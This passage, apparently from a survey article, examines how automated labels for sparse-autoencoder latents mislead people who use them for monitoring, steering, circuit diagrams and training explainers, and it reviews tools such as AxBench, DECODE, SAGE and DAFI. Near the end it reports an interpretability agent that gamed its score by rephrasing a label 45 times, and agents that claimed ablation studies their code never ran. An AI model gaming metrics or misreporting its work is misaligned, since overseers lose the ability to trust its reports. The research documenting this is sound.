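To make their phrases easier to survey, Kopf and colleagues sorted 300 of them into 50 groups and had Gemini name each group. Some groups got no concise name. The group called "Technology and Specifications" includes a phrase about textiles, food and medicinal substances, so naming groups can bring back the vague umbrella terms that separate phrases should avoid.

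Writing the phrases also takes a lot of compute. PRISM takes about nine minutes per unit on one GPU, so labelling all of GPT-2 XL's roughly 307,000 neurons would take more than five years.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter latents by how specific their explanations are, and its prompt treats "broad comma lists" as vague. This makes sense for loosely related topics, but the filter could also reject an exact list of a unit's modes.

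A reasonable approach is to start with one phrase and add another only if it covers active inputs that the first one misses and adds few inactive ones. Giving each phrase's share of the unit's activity makes the list easier to use. For the invented unit, the label would be "recipes (50%), court rulings (30%), weather reports (20%)".

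## How does each error mislead the people who use labels?

A test of a label starts from the phrase and predicts when the unit will fire. People who use the label usually reason the other way, from the unit to the text. If a unit with the label "legal advice" fires on a message, they conclude that the message contains legal advice, and if it stays silent, that the message contains none. The unit then serves as a detector for its own label, and the two measures change places:

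$$\text{detector recall} = \text{label precision} \qquad \text{detector precision} = \text{label recall}$$

Suppose 10,000 messages on a chat service contain legal advice, and 1,000 of those concern tax law.

| The unit fires on | Its label | Label precision | Label recall | As a detector for its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 1,000 tax-law messages | legal advice | 0.10 | 1.00 | misses 9,000 of 10,000 legal-advice messages |
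| all 10,000 legal-advice messages | tax law | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9,000 of its 10,000 alarms are not about tax |

A label that is too broad causes misses, and one that is too narrow causes false alarms. This is easy to get backwards, because "too broad" suggests a detector that goes off too often.

### Monitoring

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. A reviewer who opens ten alarms from the "tax law" unit will find about nine that have nothing to do with tax, and will distrust the label. Ten alarms from the "legal advice" unit will all contain legal advice, so the same check makes the reviewer more confident in a detector that misses nine in ten messages containing legal advice. To find that error, someone has to read messages that raised no alarm.

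Counting alarms is misleading in both cases. With the broad label, an operator concludes that legal advice is a tenth as common as it is. With the narrow one, the operator concludes that tax questions are ten times as common as they are. The correct number follows from the definitions:

$$\text{inputs that fit the label} = \text{alarms} \times \frac{\text{label recall}}{\text{label precision}}$$

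The errors can also cancel in a count. If precision and recall are both 0.5, the number of alarms equals the number of real cases, even though half the alarms are false and half the real cases are missed.

Raising the activation threshold may reduce the false alarms from a narrow label, but no threshold recovers messages on which the unit is silent.

A label's precision can also drop when the monitored text changes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a "refusal" feature that earlier researchers identified on chat data but that did not carry over to web text. A monitor built on such a feature could pass every test on chats and still miss refusals elsewhere.

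### How well latents detect what their labels name

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of harm directly in *AxBench*. For each of four layers in Google's Gemma 2 models, they took 500 published labels of Gemma Scope latents from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each labelled concept. They also included ordinary responses without the concept, and hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

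They compared two ways of choosing a latent as the detector. The first used the latent that carries the label. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, confirms that this baseline does not search for a better latent. The second tried every latent on 144 training texts and kept the one that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The score is inverse AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a latent that always fires more strongly on texts with the concept.

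| Model and layer | Latent that carries the label | Latent chosen by examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.735 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.755 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.631 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.659 | 0.907 |
| Average | 0.695 | 0.917 |

An average of 0.695 becomes 0.39 on the clarity scale that Puri and colleagues use. If a latent with that score were either on or off, and never fired on texts outside its label, it would miss about 61% of the texts its label describes. Real activations vary in strength, so this is only a rough guide.

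On the same scale, the two scores for Gemma 2 2B are 0.47 and 0.51, close to the 0.43 that Puri and colleagues found for Neuronpedia's labels in the smaller of their two SAEs.

The harm is measured, but its cause is less certain, because an overly broad label, a wrong label and a latent that fires unreliably would all lower the score. Labels that are too narrow probably matter less here, since inverse AUC tends not to detect them. Wu and colleagues blame Neuronpedia's labels at least in part, because they often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

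The gap between the two columns may also overstate what better labels could achieve. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary responses without it, so a latent chosen by examples could be partly detecting GPT-4o-mini's style. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which shows how much surface differences can help. The hard negatives make style a less useful clue, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too.

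### Searching for a latent

If a tax-law latent is labeled "legal advice", someone who searches the dictionary for that phrase will probably conclude that this one latent covers the whole topic and stop looking, so they miss the latents for contracts and employment law. Someone who searches for "tax law" may not find the latent, and may conclude that the dictionary has none for the subject.

A narrow label also causes false reassurance, because searches can miss the latent. If a latent fires on all legal advice but has the label "tax law", a search for "employment law" won't return it. This matters most when the search is a safety check. A developer who finds no label about forged documents may report that the model has no latent for them, when the search has only shown that no explainer wrote those words.

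A search by label returns the latent that carries the phrase, but in *AxBench* another latent in the same dictionary usually detected the concept much better. The definitions also imply that a search can find nothing when a suitable latent exists, which gives false reassurance. The *AxBench* results don't show how often this happens, because every concept in the benchmark started from some latent's label.

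Some latents have no label. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning they had never fired on its text collection. They wrote prompts based on the words each latent makes more likely in the model's output. These prompts activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, and 9% of those from the layers of neurons in between.

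Most of the revived latents responded to a two-token prompt made up of a start marker and one other token. Sentences written by a language model activated only 12% of them. Many of these latents may therefore never matter in ordinary text, but the label "dead" still reflected the limits of Neuronpedia's text collection more than a property of the latents.

*Position*, a 2025 paper that recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, distinguishes this use from detecting or steering known ones. Labels matter more for discovery because someone looking for a known concept can collect examples and choose a latent by its activity, as Wu and colleagues did, while someone looking for unknown concepts has only the labels to rely on.

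### Removing or amplifying a latent

Developers sometimes steer a model by suppressing a latent to remove a behaviour or amplifying it to encourage one. We assume for now that a latent promotes the same topic that activates it.

| Action | Label too broad: "legal advice" on a tax-law latent | Label too narrow: "tax law" on a legal-advice latent |
|---|---|---|
| suppress the latent | most legal advice remains | all legal advice suffers |
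| amplify the latent | answers drift towards tax | answers drift towards law in general |
| likely wrong conclusion | the model no longer gives legal advice | only tax answers have changed |

A quick test may miss either mistake. The suppression seems to have worked if the developer happens to test the first model on tax questions. In the second case, even a large set of tax questions won't reveal the mistake, because the damage affects questions that the label doesn't cover.

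These conclusions come from reasoning about the definitions. Measurements of steering mostly cover how well it works and what else it changes, and don't separate broad labels from narrow ones. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering a single latent is rarely clean and that people usually discover the side effects only afterwards. It tries to predict these effects from properties such as how often the latent fires and which other latents fire with it. Screening latents this way made steering cleaner on new text, but different aspects improved in different models.

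*AxBench* gives a reason to doubt that better input labels would be enough for steering. Wu and colleagues amplified latents while the model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score, a harmonic mean of the three ratings, averaged 0.165 for latents that carried the label and 0.157 for latents chosen by examples, although the latter were much better at detecting the concept. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894.

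### Right about inputs, silent about outputs

A label can describe a latent's inputs with perfect precision and recall and still mislead someone who wants to change the model's output. One latent described by Gur-Arieh and colleagues fires mainly on sentences about finance and competition in business, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but nobody could predict the effect from the label "business competition".

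This fault is different from being too broad or too narrow, and needs a different remedy. Rewriting "business competition" as "competition between companies over prices" might make the label more precise, but it would still not mention war.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how often ordinary labels describe a latent's effect. They amplified the latent and two random ones in turn, and had a language model pick which of the three sets of output matched the label. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the model picked the right set 49% of the time when labels were written from activating text, and 57% when they were written from the words the latent most directly promotes. Guessing would give 33%. If the model guessed whenever a label didn't help, the labels were informative for about 24% and 35% of latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy.

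They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents:

| Relation between the input label and the output label | Share |
|---|---|
| similar | 41% |
| different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| the output label is more general | 23% |
| no clear relation | 13% |

The sample included only labels that had passed both an input test and an output test, so the shares may differ for latents in general. Even in this favourable sample, an input label was often a poor guide to the latent's effect.

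*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by scoring latents instead of labels. The input score measured how well a latent captures a pattern in the input, and the output score measured whether it has an understandable effect on the output. Few latents scored highly on both. Leaving out latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which suggests that some of the poor steering results came from choosing latents by what activates them.

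The output can also change in ways that neither kind of short label mentions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a Gemma latent that activated most strongly on statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". When they steered the model away from this latent's direction, the share of answers with such disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as the label would suggest. But the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" also rose, from 6% to 100%. The text stayed fluent, so a check for broken output would have missed this change.

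It is hard to say how common such switches are. The result is based on 36 answers at each steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 latents in a small Qwen model, and no other fluent switch passed.

Another of their experiments tested three Qwen latents with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Pushing against any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Pushing against all three at once replaced ingredients or tools with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. Five other sets of three latents never produced this pattern in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. The combined push was about twice as strong as each single push, which accounts for part of the difference between their effects.

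The three labels may still be right about inputs despite these results. The experiment subtracted each latent's direction at every token, including tokens where the latent was probably inactive, whereas setting an inactive latent to zero would have changed nothing. A user who wants to remove a concept needs to know which operation a tool performs, because an accurate input label predicts where zeroing the latent has an effect but not where subtracting its direction does.

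### Reading a diagram of a model's computation

Researchers also draw diagrams of how a model reached an answer. Each node is a latent that was active on the prompt, and each arrow shows how much one latent contributed to another. The labels name the nodes, so a reader tends to take the labels as steps in the model's reasoning.

A node appears only if its latent is active, so whether its label is true of the prompt depends on the label's recall. If a latent for legal advice is labeled "tax law" and appears on a question about divorce, the reader wrongly concludes that the model treated divorce as a tax matter. A broad label is less misleading here, because "legal advice" on a tax-law latent is vague but still true of a tax question.

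Broad labels mislead readers when a node is missing. On the divorce question, the latent labelled "legal advice" doesn't activate, and the reader may conclude that the model didn't recognise a legal question. Latents with other labels may have represented it.

Errors add up along a path. If a path has four nodes, each with a label recall of 0.8, and the errors are independent, all four labels are right only 41% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because the nodes in a diagram often have strong activations, which labels tend to describe better. Labels that describe only a latent's inputs also can't explain the arrows, because they don't cover the latent's effect on the next one.

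Lee and colleagues give an example in which a wrong label changes a conclusion about bias. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish must choose a gender, and one neuron determines whether it uses the masculine form. In their imagined data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so the labels "doctor" and "man" both fit the neuron perfectly. If the neuron is labeled "doctor", the model seems to infer gender from profession, but if it is labeled "man", the neuron merely carries the person's gender and its role is not evidence of bias.

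New inputs could show whether the neuron follows "doctor" or gender. If it follows gender, it will be inactive for a woman who is a doctor and active for a man who is a nurse, so the label "doctor" is both too broad and too narrow. Lee and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment. The harm to readers of diagrams is also argued rather than measured.

### Labels as training data

Labels also serve as the correct answers when researchers train a model to write new labels. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several language models on Neuronpedia's labels for latents in Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a latent's direction and had to produce its label. A judge then compared the models' labels for unseen latents with Neuronpedia's and scored each from 0 to 1.

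They examined 100 new labels that had scored zero and traced each failure to its source:

| Source of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| poor original label | 43.5% |
| mistake by the trained explainer | 27% |
| latent that fires too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| mistake by the judge | 11% |

In one case, the latent fired on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but Neuronpedia's label described technical terms about computation. The trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, and received a score of zero for that description.

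Poor original labels caused more of these failures than the explainer did, so they measurably harmed the evaluation. The 43.5% figure can't be applied to Neuronpedia's labels as a whole, because the sample contained only zero scores, where bad original labels are likely to be overrepresented. The category also combines ambiguous labels with incorrect ones.

Labels that are too broad or too narrow may do more lasting damage than labels that are plainly wrong, because the judge barely penalises them. For example, its instructions give 4 out of 5, a score of 0.75, to a new label about jazz musicians and concerts when the original label is about music. An explainer could therefore copy the wrong level of detail from its training data and still score well.

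Training may remove some random mistakes, since an explainer can't easily learn errors that follow no pattern. The trained Llama model's labels had a slightly higher average simulation score than the originals (45.1 vs. 43.3 out of 100). But if the original labels regularly leave out conditions on the context, the explainer can learn to leave them out too. The higher score is weak evidence against this, because simulation often fails to detect that a label is too broad. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened. One way to counter the risk is to reward labels that produce activating text, as SAEExplainer's later training did.

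## How can a user confirm or challenge a label?

Anyone who can run new text through a model and read a unit's activation can test the unit's label directly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a label as a hypothesis to test on unseen examples and hard negatives.

### Checking one unit

1. Choose an activation threshold and read about 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the activation range, before looking at the label.
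2. Write a phrase that covers the passages, or several phrases if they fall into unrelated groups.
3. Read the published label, write varied texts that fit it, and record the share that activate the unit.
4. Write near misses, which differ from those texts in one respect, and record which of them activate the unit.
5. Collect new activating passages that don't fit the label and look for groups among them.
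6. Take the texts that fit the label but don't activate the unit, find out which other latents fire on them, and compare those latents' examples with the unit's.

A label should be tested on passages that were not used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws the writing and testing passages from separate sets of articles, so a label that only lists the topics of the writing passages will do badly on the test passages.

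It is best to decide whether each text fits the label before looking at its activation. Suppose the published label for the "stop" unit is "'stop' after 'don't'":

| Text | Fits the label | Unit fires | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't stop now" | yes | yes | supports the label |
| "Please stop now" | no | no | the preceding word matters |
| "Don't go now" | no | no | the word "stop" matters |
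| "They won't stop now" | no | yes | the label is too narrow |

Paraphrases are useful for testing labels about meaning, but not labels about particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rewrites activating passages, keeping the content but changing the wording.

Test texts also need enough context. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 2 2B on almost every token in its vocabulary, each by itself, and one latent fired on none of them. When they put "Despite" before each token, the latent fired on 39, including "soundness" and "flawless".

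A label can get a perfect result on a few texts even when its precision is well below 1. If its true precision is 0.78, all 12 texts in a 12-text test will activate the unit in about one test out of twenty. With 30 texts, a label with a precision of about 0.90 would get a perfect result equally often.

The results suggest what to do with the label:

| Result | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| many texts that fit don't activate the unit, and they lack a condition that the active ones share | narrow the phrase | "the word 'stop'" becomes "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
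| the unit fires on related inputs outside the label | widen the phrase | "'stop' after 'don't'" gains "or 'won't'" |
| the unit fires on unrelated groups of inputs | list the modes, with their shares | recipes (50%), court rulings (30%), weather reports (20%) |
| the label holds except on a few inputs where another latent fires | note the exceptions | starts with S, except "short" |
| no phrase predicts new activations better than a phrase written for another unit | withhold the label | "no reliable label", with examples from each quarter of the range |
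| none of these problems appears | keep the label | the label, with the threshold and the number of texts tested |

A label can need more than one of these changes, and a changed label needs new test texts.

Some labels look doubtful before any test. The filtering prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* marks down words such as "things" and "terms", and explanations that describe only the topic of the whole sentence. The survey mentions another warning sign, which is that a label fits unrelated latents equally well.

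### Three experts and 16,384 latents

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how much human reading adds to automated scores. The DECODE interface lets users check a whole dictionary of latents, in this case 16,384 from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9b, and shows 20 activating examples per latent, spread over the activation range.

Three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each labeled every latent. Each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. The interface groups similar phrases from the three labels to show where the labels agree.

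Users work through three stages:

1. They compare pairs of latents with similar decoder directions and mark pairs that split one concept arbitrarily.
2. They judge whether the labels of the remaining latents match the examples.
3. For labels that don't match, they decide what went wrong.

Three researchers with experience in interpretability each used DECODE for about two hours. By the end, every latent had one of five categories:

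| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| incoherent splitting | two latents divide a concept without a clear boundary | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| well explained | the labels capture the pattern in the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| missed syntax | the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word part | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| missed context | the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
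| noisy activation | the examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

The experts assigned these categories by hand for only 88, 85 and 106 latents respectively. A classifier extended their judgements to the other latents, mainly using scores and activation statistics.

To evaluate these judgements, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 latents that at least one expert had categorised by hand. They compared the results using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The scores-only baseline applied fixed rules to automated measures.

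| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| scores only | 0.36 |
| one expert, hand-assigned and spread | 0.37–0.41 |
| two experts | 0.50–0.54 |
| all three experts | 0.62 |
| one expert, hand-assigned only | 0.60–0.65 |
| one expert, spread only | 0.23–0.29 |

The baseline called 58% of the noisy latents well explained and recognised only 10% of them as noisy. The individual experts recognised 67% to 87%. The baseline's cutoff was lenient, since it accepted labels with an average score above 0.35, although guessing would score 0.5. A stricter cutoff might have accepted fewer noisy latents, but would also have rejected more good labels. The experts were worse than the baseline at recognising well-explained latents (55% to 75%, compared with 84%) and incoherent splits (23% to 44%, compared with 77%).

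The group's score of 0.62 is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. At least one expert had assigned a category by hand to every latent in the reference set, so the group result didn't depend on spread labels. Kim and colleagues found that most of the group's gain came from replacing spread labels with hand-assigned ones, and very little came from voting.

The reference set has no independent ground truth. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the authors judged each latent, and the author chose the final category after consulting the model's reasons. The scores therefore measure agreement with one person's reading. The set also contains many difficult latents because the interface was designed to select ambiguous ones.

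DECODE has no category for polysemantic latents. Experts could easily class a latent that fires on recipes, court rulings and weather reports as "noisy activation", although listing those three kinds of text would describe it exactly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such latents may need their own category. The experts classed 43% to 46% of the dictionary as noise, but this doesn't show that all of those latents lack an accurate description.

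Experts could also accept labels that are too broad, because every example they read activates the latent. Only the automated scores use text that doesn't activate it. That text comes from random passages, and the experts gave the scores little weight. One expert wanted to type in new text to see whether a latent would fire, which DECODE doesn't allow.

### "Sta" and "state"

One expert found a fault by comparing two latents side by side. Latent 13143 fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while latent 13256 fired on "state". Each label looked right alone, but the first latent seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". The expert marked the pair as incoherent splitting.

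This looks like absorption. The label "the word 'state'" may be exact for latent 13256, but the label "words starting with 'sta'" for latent 13143 needs an exception. DECODE removes both latents from further checks, but a user could keep both and add the exception to the label for 13143.

The exception still needs a direct test because the comparison view shows only eight activating examples per latent. Testing the latent on sentences with "state", "states", "statement" and "status" would show whether the exception is real and how far it extends.

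DECODE probably misses some pairs of this kind. By default, it compares only latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.40, and absorbing latents can be less similar than that. Experts can lower the cutoff, but they will then have more pairs to read.

### Why the examples should come first

Another expert read the explainers' shared phrases before reading the examples. For latent 10361, the shared phrase was "missing". The expert found few examples that matched it and marked the labels as needing revision. On a second look, the expert noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the judgement.

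The same expert reversed two more judgements in this way. Kim and colleagues attribute all three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to interpret evidence in light of what one saw first. The two experts who usually read the examples first didn't show this effect. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that interfaces show examples before labels.

Three reversals by one person are limited evidence, but the design may also have missed errors in the other direction. Only labels that an expert had rejected went on to a second review, so an expert who accepted a bad label because of anchoring would have had no prompt to reconsider it.

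### SAGE: an agent that tests its own labels

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, automated the cycle of proposing and testing labels. GPT-5 writes four candidate labels from a latent's ten strongest passages. For each candidate, it then writes a test text, measures the latent's activation on it and chooses one of four outcomes:

- accept the candidate if the latent responds as expected
- reject it if repeated tests fail
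- refine it if the match is partial
- keep it but write a different test if the result contradicts the prediction

When the tests end, SAGE combines the accepted candidates into a final label, which can list several patterns.

Han and colleagues compared these labels with Neuronpedia's on 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in three models. Generation accuracy is the share of label-based sentences that activate the latent above half its recorded maximum. Prediction accuracy is the simulation correlation on unseen passages. The table averages the four layers:

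| Model | Generation: Neuronpedia | Generation: SAGE | Prediction: Neuronpedia | Prediction: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The large gains in generation suggest that SAGE mainly corrects labels that are too broad. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one Qwen latent covered English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". The generation test can't show whether SAGE's narrower labels leave out other modes.

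Another example mostly confirms an existing label. Neuronpedia described a Gemma latent as responding to thread synchronisation in code, especially locks. SAGE found that the latent did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door", which is consistent with that label.

### Testing just outside the label

Liu and colleagues built an agent called DAFI that tests a label on texts that fit it and on near misses that don't. It measures the share of fitting texts that activate the latent and the share of near misses that don't activate it. A label passes if both shares are at least 0.8, and the overall input score is their harmonic mean.

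On 100 Gemma 2 2B latents, DAFI's input score was 91.4 out of 100, compared with 78.3 for SAGE. DAFI had an advantage because it revises its labels using this same test, but its labels already scored 82.1 before revision, so revision accounts for only part of the difference.

One of DAFI's repair rules seems to narrow a label that should be broadened. If the latent fires on near misses outside the label, the label is too narrow, but the rule is to add exclusions. This could raise the score if the next near misses come from the newly excluded area and happen not to activate the latent, but the original near misses would still be outside the label.

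A label can also score perfectly on both tests and still be too narrow. One latent fired on "InThe" at a strength of 40.25, and on the Italian words "Nella" and "Nel" at 17.75 and 15.25. The label "Italian prepositional articles" scored 1.0 on both tests, although it leaves out the stronger activation on "InThe".

### When several labels compete

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests candidate labels for a latent. For each label, the agent writes 12 texts expected to activate the latent and 12 matched controls. It ranks the labels on seven measures, revises them and tests again. If several labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports them all and flags the latent as polysemantic.

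One latent was left with two competing labels, "coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research. Keeping both is better than forcing them into one phrase, but a tie could also mean that neither is good. Testing whether each label covers activations the other misses would help show whether both are needed or neither fits.

A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each original competed with up to four revisions, which makes these figures weaker evidence that revision improves labels. If an original and four revisions were ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time.

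### An audit of 50 labels

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne audited labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library. They read the labels for the first 50 latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary and judged whether each was complete, concise, clearly bounded, robust to edge cases and explicit about any effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50, or 38%, failed:

| Main fault | Labels |
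|---|---|
| too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| described the input when the latent was mainly about the output | 7 |
| unclear or too long | 3 |
| factually wrong | 2 |

In this small sample, 14% of labels were too broad or too narrow, so the 38% figure is not the rate of those errors. One of the factually wrong labels described short substrings, but the latent fired on tokens ending in "u". One of the overlong labels used 89 words to list days and time ranges in event announcements.

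Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that runs four kinds of test: texts that should activate the latent, texts that shouldn't, pairs that differ in one element, and deliberate attempts to disprove the label. For a latent about recorded evidence, for example, the agent tried sentences about music videos to see whether the word "video" was enough to activate it.

They compared the agent's labels with Delphi's and with labels written by human experts for 27 latents:

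| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |
| agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless consider the human labels better, because the experts wrote them to meet the audit's criteria. One expert label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. If the latent fires on all three phrases, Delphi's label is too narrow despite its higher score.

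The scores don't show which labels are more accurate, because the language model that did the scoring may have struggled with detailed labels, or some of the conditions the experts added may have been wrong. A user could test this example directly with new sentences containing "thus far" and "to date".

The agent also sometimes tried to raise its score instead of investigating the latent. In one run, it tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times for a gain of about 2%. It rarely used its tool for testing a latent's effects on the output, because those findings didn't raise the detection or fuzzing scores. Checking each latent cost between $0.39 and $1.70, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000.

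### What still needs a person

Agents can write and run many more tests than a person can, but someone still has to decide what the label means and whether each test is fair. For example, "Please stop now" is a near miss for the label "'stop' after 'don't'", but it fits the label "the word 'stop'". If a language model sorts such texts inconsistently, the precision and recall calculated from its answers are unreliable.

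The intended use also determines which errors are worth testing for, such as the exception in the "sta" latent.

A user should also check the test log against the agent's summary, confirm that the reported texts and activations exist, and rerun a few of them. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports cases in which agents claimed to have run ablation studies, which test the effect of removing a component, but their code showed that they had not.

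Agreement with an expert's published explanation isn't enough to confirm a label. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studied explanations of larger model components, warns that expert explanations can be subjective or incomplete and that an agent may reproduce published findings from memory. An agent could similarly repeat a published label it saw in training. Checking the label against new texts is a better test because the unit's activations on them don't depend on what anyone has published.
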